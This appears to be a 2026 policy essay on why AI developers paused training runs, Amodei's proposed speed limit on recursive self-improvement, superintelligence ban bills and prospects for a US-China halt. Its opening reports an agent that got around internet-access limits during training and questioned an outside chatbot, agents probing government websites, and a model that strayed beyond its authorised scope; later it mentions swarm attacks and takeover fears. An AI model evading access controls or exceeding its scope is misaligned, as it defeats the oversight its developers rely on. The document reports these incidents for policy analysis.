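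OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its top models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release the next version of its leading model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

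Anthropic said it delayed in November to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model, from theft. No accident prompted the delay.

| Company | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
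| Anthropic, August | External tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, until January |

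No company appears to have stopped because another did. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back in August, but each was dealing with its own accidents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is scornful of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Release dates don't show when a company was training, so rivals may have paused at some point, but there is no sign in the dates that they stopped together.

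The stops count against the racing assumption, at least in its strict form. After an accident a company may face lawsuits, official investigations and the theft of its work, so stopping for a while can be in its own interest. But that interest is limited, because the company would bear only a small part of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and its rivals are close behind. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, which led to many deaths.

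### How much the November delay was worth

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if the results aren't good enough by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it gets better at spotting misuse.

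Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. The best evidence of a delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, where the company told investors in October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

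Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, models the delay and estimates that it postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, because Anthropic continued its research while it held back the training run. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher, and any such model depends heavily on guesses about how AI will speed up its own development.

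Amodei and Lifland could both be right. By waiting six weeks, a company may lose a good part of its lead and still give the world only about one extra day for every two or three weeks it waits. If so, a company that stops one training run by itself gives up a lot for very little safety, which is a reason to want rules that bind everyone and cover research as well.

### Amodei's speed limit

In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he had changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a similar swarm with greater abilities could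 do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing progress does not mean halting it. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan.

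In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies can profit from. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The models of competition predict that a frontrunner will favour a slower race.

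The sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a requirement that safety keep up before companies advance further. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

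Lifland likes the idea but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14-day waits, he revised that speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Even if six more generations of models came between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous stage, the waits would total only 84 days.

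### Amodei's reasons against a pause

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. Only the point about authoritarian states bears much on feasibility. The benefits and the prospects for safety are reasons not to want a pause.

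The fear of authoritarian states is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weak one against a joint stop. Amodei's own September plan includes a series of agreements with China that ends in a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered the November essay by promoting the superintelligence ban he has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders. Their bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere.

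Lifland would go further and pause American research first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He would have little time, since Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, think the lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress comes from following American work. If the United States stopped, China would then slow down somewhat, though they don't claim that it would stop too.

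Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Casar's reply, that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", implies that people could keep the benefits of weaker systems. How much they would keep depends on which systems the law bans. A halt that ended once researchers could reliably align AI would only delay the remaining benefits, but Bostrom stresses that people would die waiting for them.

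Amodei is confident about safety because he thinks the danger depends on developers' choices. They decide how carefully to train a model, how closely to examine it and whether to hold it back, and he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods are "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Common Dreams (2026) reported his view that nothing in the plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. The plan might therefore not give developers the time Amodei says they need, though this doesn't show that people can't build AI safely.

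Westover and Sheffield oppose regulating AI model by model, under any scheme that lets a company deploy a model once it has persuaded outside auditors that the model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and dangerous work would probably continue "with a stamp of approval". The paper adds that even a perfect test for dangerous deployments would not be enough, because a company might build a model, rightly decide not to deploy it, and then lose it to thieves who would.

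That argument bears directly on the claim that AI risk is uniquely technical. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he expects a technical solution, while his critics want a halt partly because they don't expect such a solution soon. Lifland thinks safe superintelligence needs many years of slower progress, far more time than any American lead would provide.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he thinks at least one leading company could stop. It is hard to see how this fits with Anthropic's February policy, under which it would carry on without adequate safeguards if a competitor was close behind. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks people should judge the company by its conduct. In a post that Common Dreams reprinted, he wrote that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would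 override some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they threatened imminent catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a better case than Amodei does that halting AI development is "infeasible". In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. To keep the same abilities under control, regulators would therefore have to watch ever more countries, firms and kinds of computer, until they had something close to a world government. He also sees little reason to expect dramatic gains in people's ability to control AI, so regulators would have no obvious point at which to stop. His tenfold figure measures the cost of using a model rather than of training a more capable one, so it may exaggerate how quickly the problem would grow,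 and a short halt would largely avoid the problem.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents it as a pause to keep humanity safe. On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill that Data for Progress polled voters on. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also from Sanders's office, the permanent ban would cover development and deployment, and a federal regulator would set the safety rules that end the pause. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

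The bill is the closest any national lawmakers in the United States have come to a policy of not building advanced AI, but it defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator could plausibly apply the wording about human performance to models already on sale. A limit that low would turn people who use today's models against the bill.

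On the day of the announcement, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Casar was still promoting it at the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump could also veto it if it passes.

Britain has a similar proposal. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that bills in both countries sought to ban superintelligence. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) from the day before listed no bill on frontier AI, so the government apparently does not back the ban.

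### The White House accord and the export ban on Fable

Within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump refused to slow down AI development. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and said that whoever wins AI wins. According to Homeland Security Newswire, he refused because he feared losing ground to China. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

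Such statements amount to assuming the largest possible advantage for the winner, which in Roussel and colleagues' model makes a joint pause harder to reach. But politicians also say such things to win votes or strengthen their negotiating position.

At the end of September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't restrict what anyone can build. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards evaluators inside companies.

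The same administration had shown in June that it could stop a company quickly, when it imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, soon after its release. It feared the model could help hackers and terrorists. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after the company adjusted its protections. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, which describes these events, argues that a permanent block on such models is unworkable because Chinese companies are only months behind and give most of their models away. It adds that holding back several generations of models would be dangerous, since the few people with access would gain great power.

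These are objections to building a model and then restricting who may use it. A halt on building would create no hidden models for a few people to exploit, though it would still need China's agreement. The Fable episode is weak evidence about a halt, but it shows that commercial pressure hadn't made the government powerless. The government got a leading product off the market at once and chose to allow it back two weeks later.

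### Talks at the United Nations and with China

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they warned of a risk to everyone. The council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them, so any halt would first need those two to agree.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement referred simply to an AI dialogue. Incident reports could keep each side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who know one another will find it easier to negotiate a larger agreement. Neither government has announced any limit on the AI it will build.

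Amodei wants the United States and China eventually to agree on a speed limit for self-improvement, similar to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. Evaluators inside American companies could see what the models were working on, but China would have to admit similar observers. A complete halt to large training runs would be easier to check than a speed limit because inspectors could have the power cut.

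### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race. They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a China locked in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if it persuades politicians not to interfere with them. Groups with inside knowledge and a stake in the competition also exaggerated the foreign threat in earlier arms races.

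Other evidence also suggests that China is not secretly racing for dominance. Its main national plan for AI, announced in August 2025, focuses on spreading the technology through industry and public services. Chinese companies also publish their models openly, and a state that expected superintelligence to decide the future would be unlikely to give its best work to its rivals.

But some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build very advanced AI. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke of superintelligence in 2025. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October of that year that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the state-run Global Times dismissed it as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according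 to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction is understandable, because Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports in the same essay. But a government that feared superintelligence might have shown more interest in a slowdown.

Public behaviour is also a poor guide to intentions. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and a country that wants to race but lacks the means may look much like one that doesn't want to. A secret project would not appear in the public record. The evidence counts against a confident claim that China is racing, but it can't show that China would hold back if it had the chips or believed the United States was close to winning.

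American conduct is also mixed. In 2024 an official commission on relations with China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, and Trump says the United States is leading and will continue to. Yet his government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture either. If the government were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, it presumably would not sell these chips to its rival.

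If neither government is fully committed to a race, talk of one could create it. China may feel compelled to compete if it keeps hearing that the winner takes everything, and in a trust game that expectation is enough to start a race.

Rendall and colleagues are nevertheless unsure about a moratorium. They doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring, and they share the worry that better algorithms would eventually defeat it. They have more hope for joint research on alignment. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

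### From a stop of weeks to a stop of decades

The companies stopped over problems they could hope to fix in weeks or months, such as weak security or an unreliable filter. A developer that halts to fix a known fault can tell its staff and investors roughly when work will resume. Nobody can estimate that date for a halt that lasts until researchers solve alignment, and under a permanent ban work would never resume. A company's willingness to wait six weeks is therefore weak evidence about whether it would wait twenty years.

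A stop also hurts a company more the longer it lasts, and the stops of 2026 did not test this. A company with a lead of several months can give up six weeks and still be ahead. Once a stop outlasts that lead, the company falls behind, loses customers, and may lose the researchers whose caution led it to stop. Anthropic's February policy suggests that it would resume before then. A lasting halt would need either a law that also applied to the company's rivals or a very unusual company.

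But a lasting halt could work differently from these pauses. Each company stopped alone, chose its own conditions for starting again, and offered only its word that it had stopped. Governments that agreed to halt together could change all of that and remove much of the competitive disadvantage, since no company would lose customers to a rival that was still building. That rivals didn't follow one company's example is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law enforced by inspectors.

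The United States has not publicly offered China a joint halt to building advanced AI, so China has not had to accept or refuse one.
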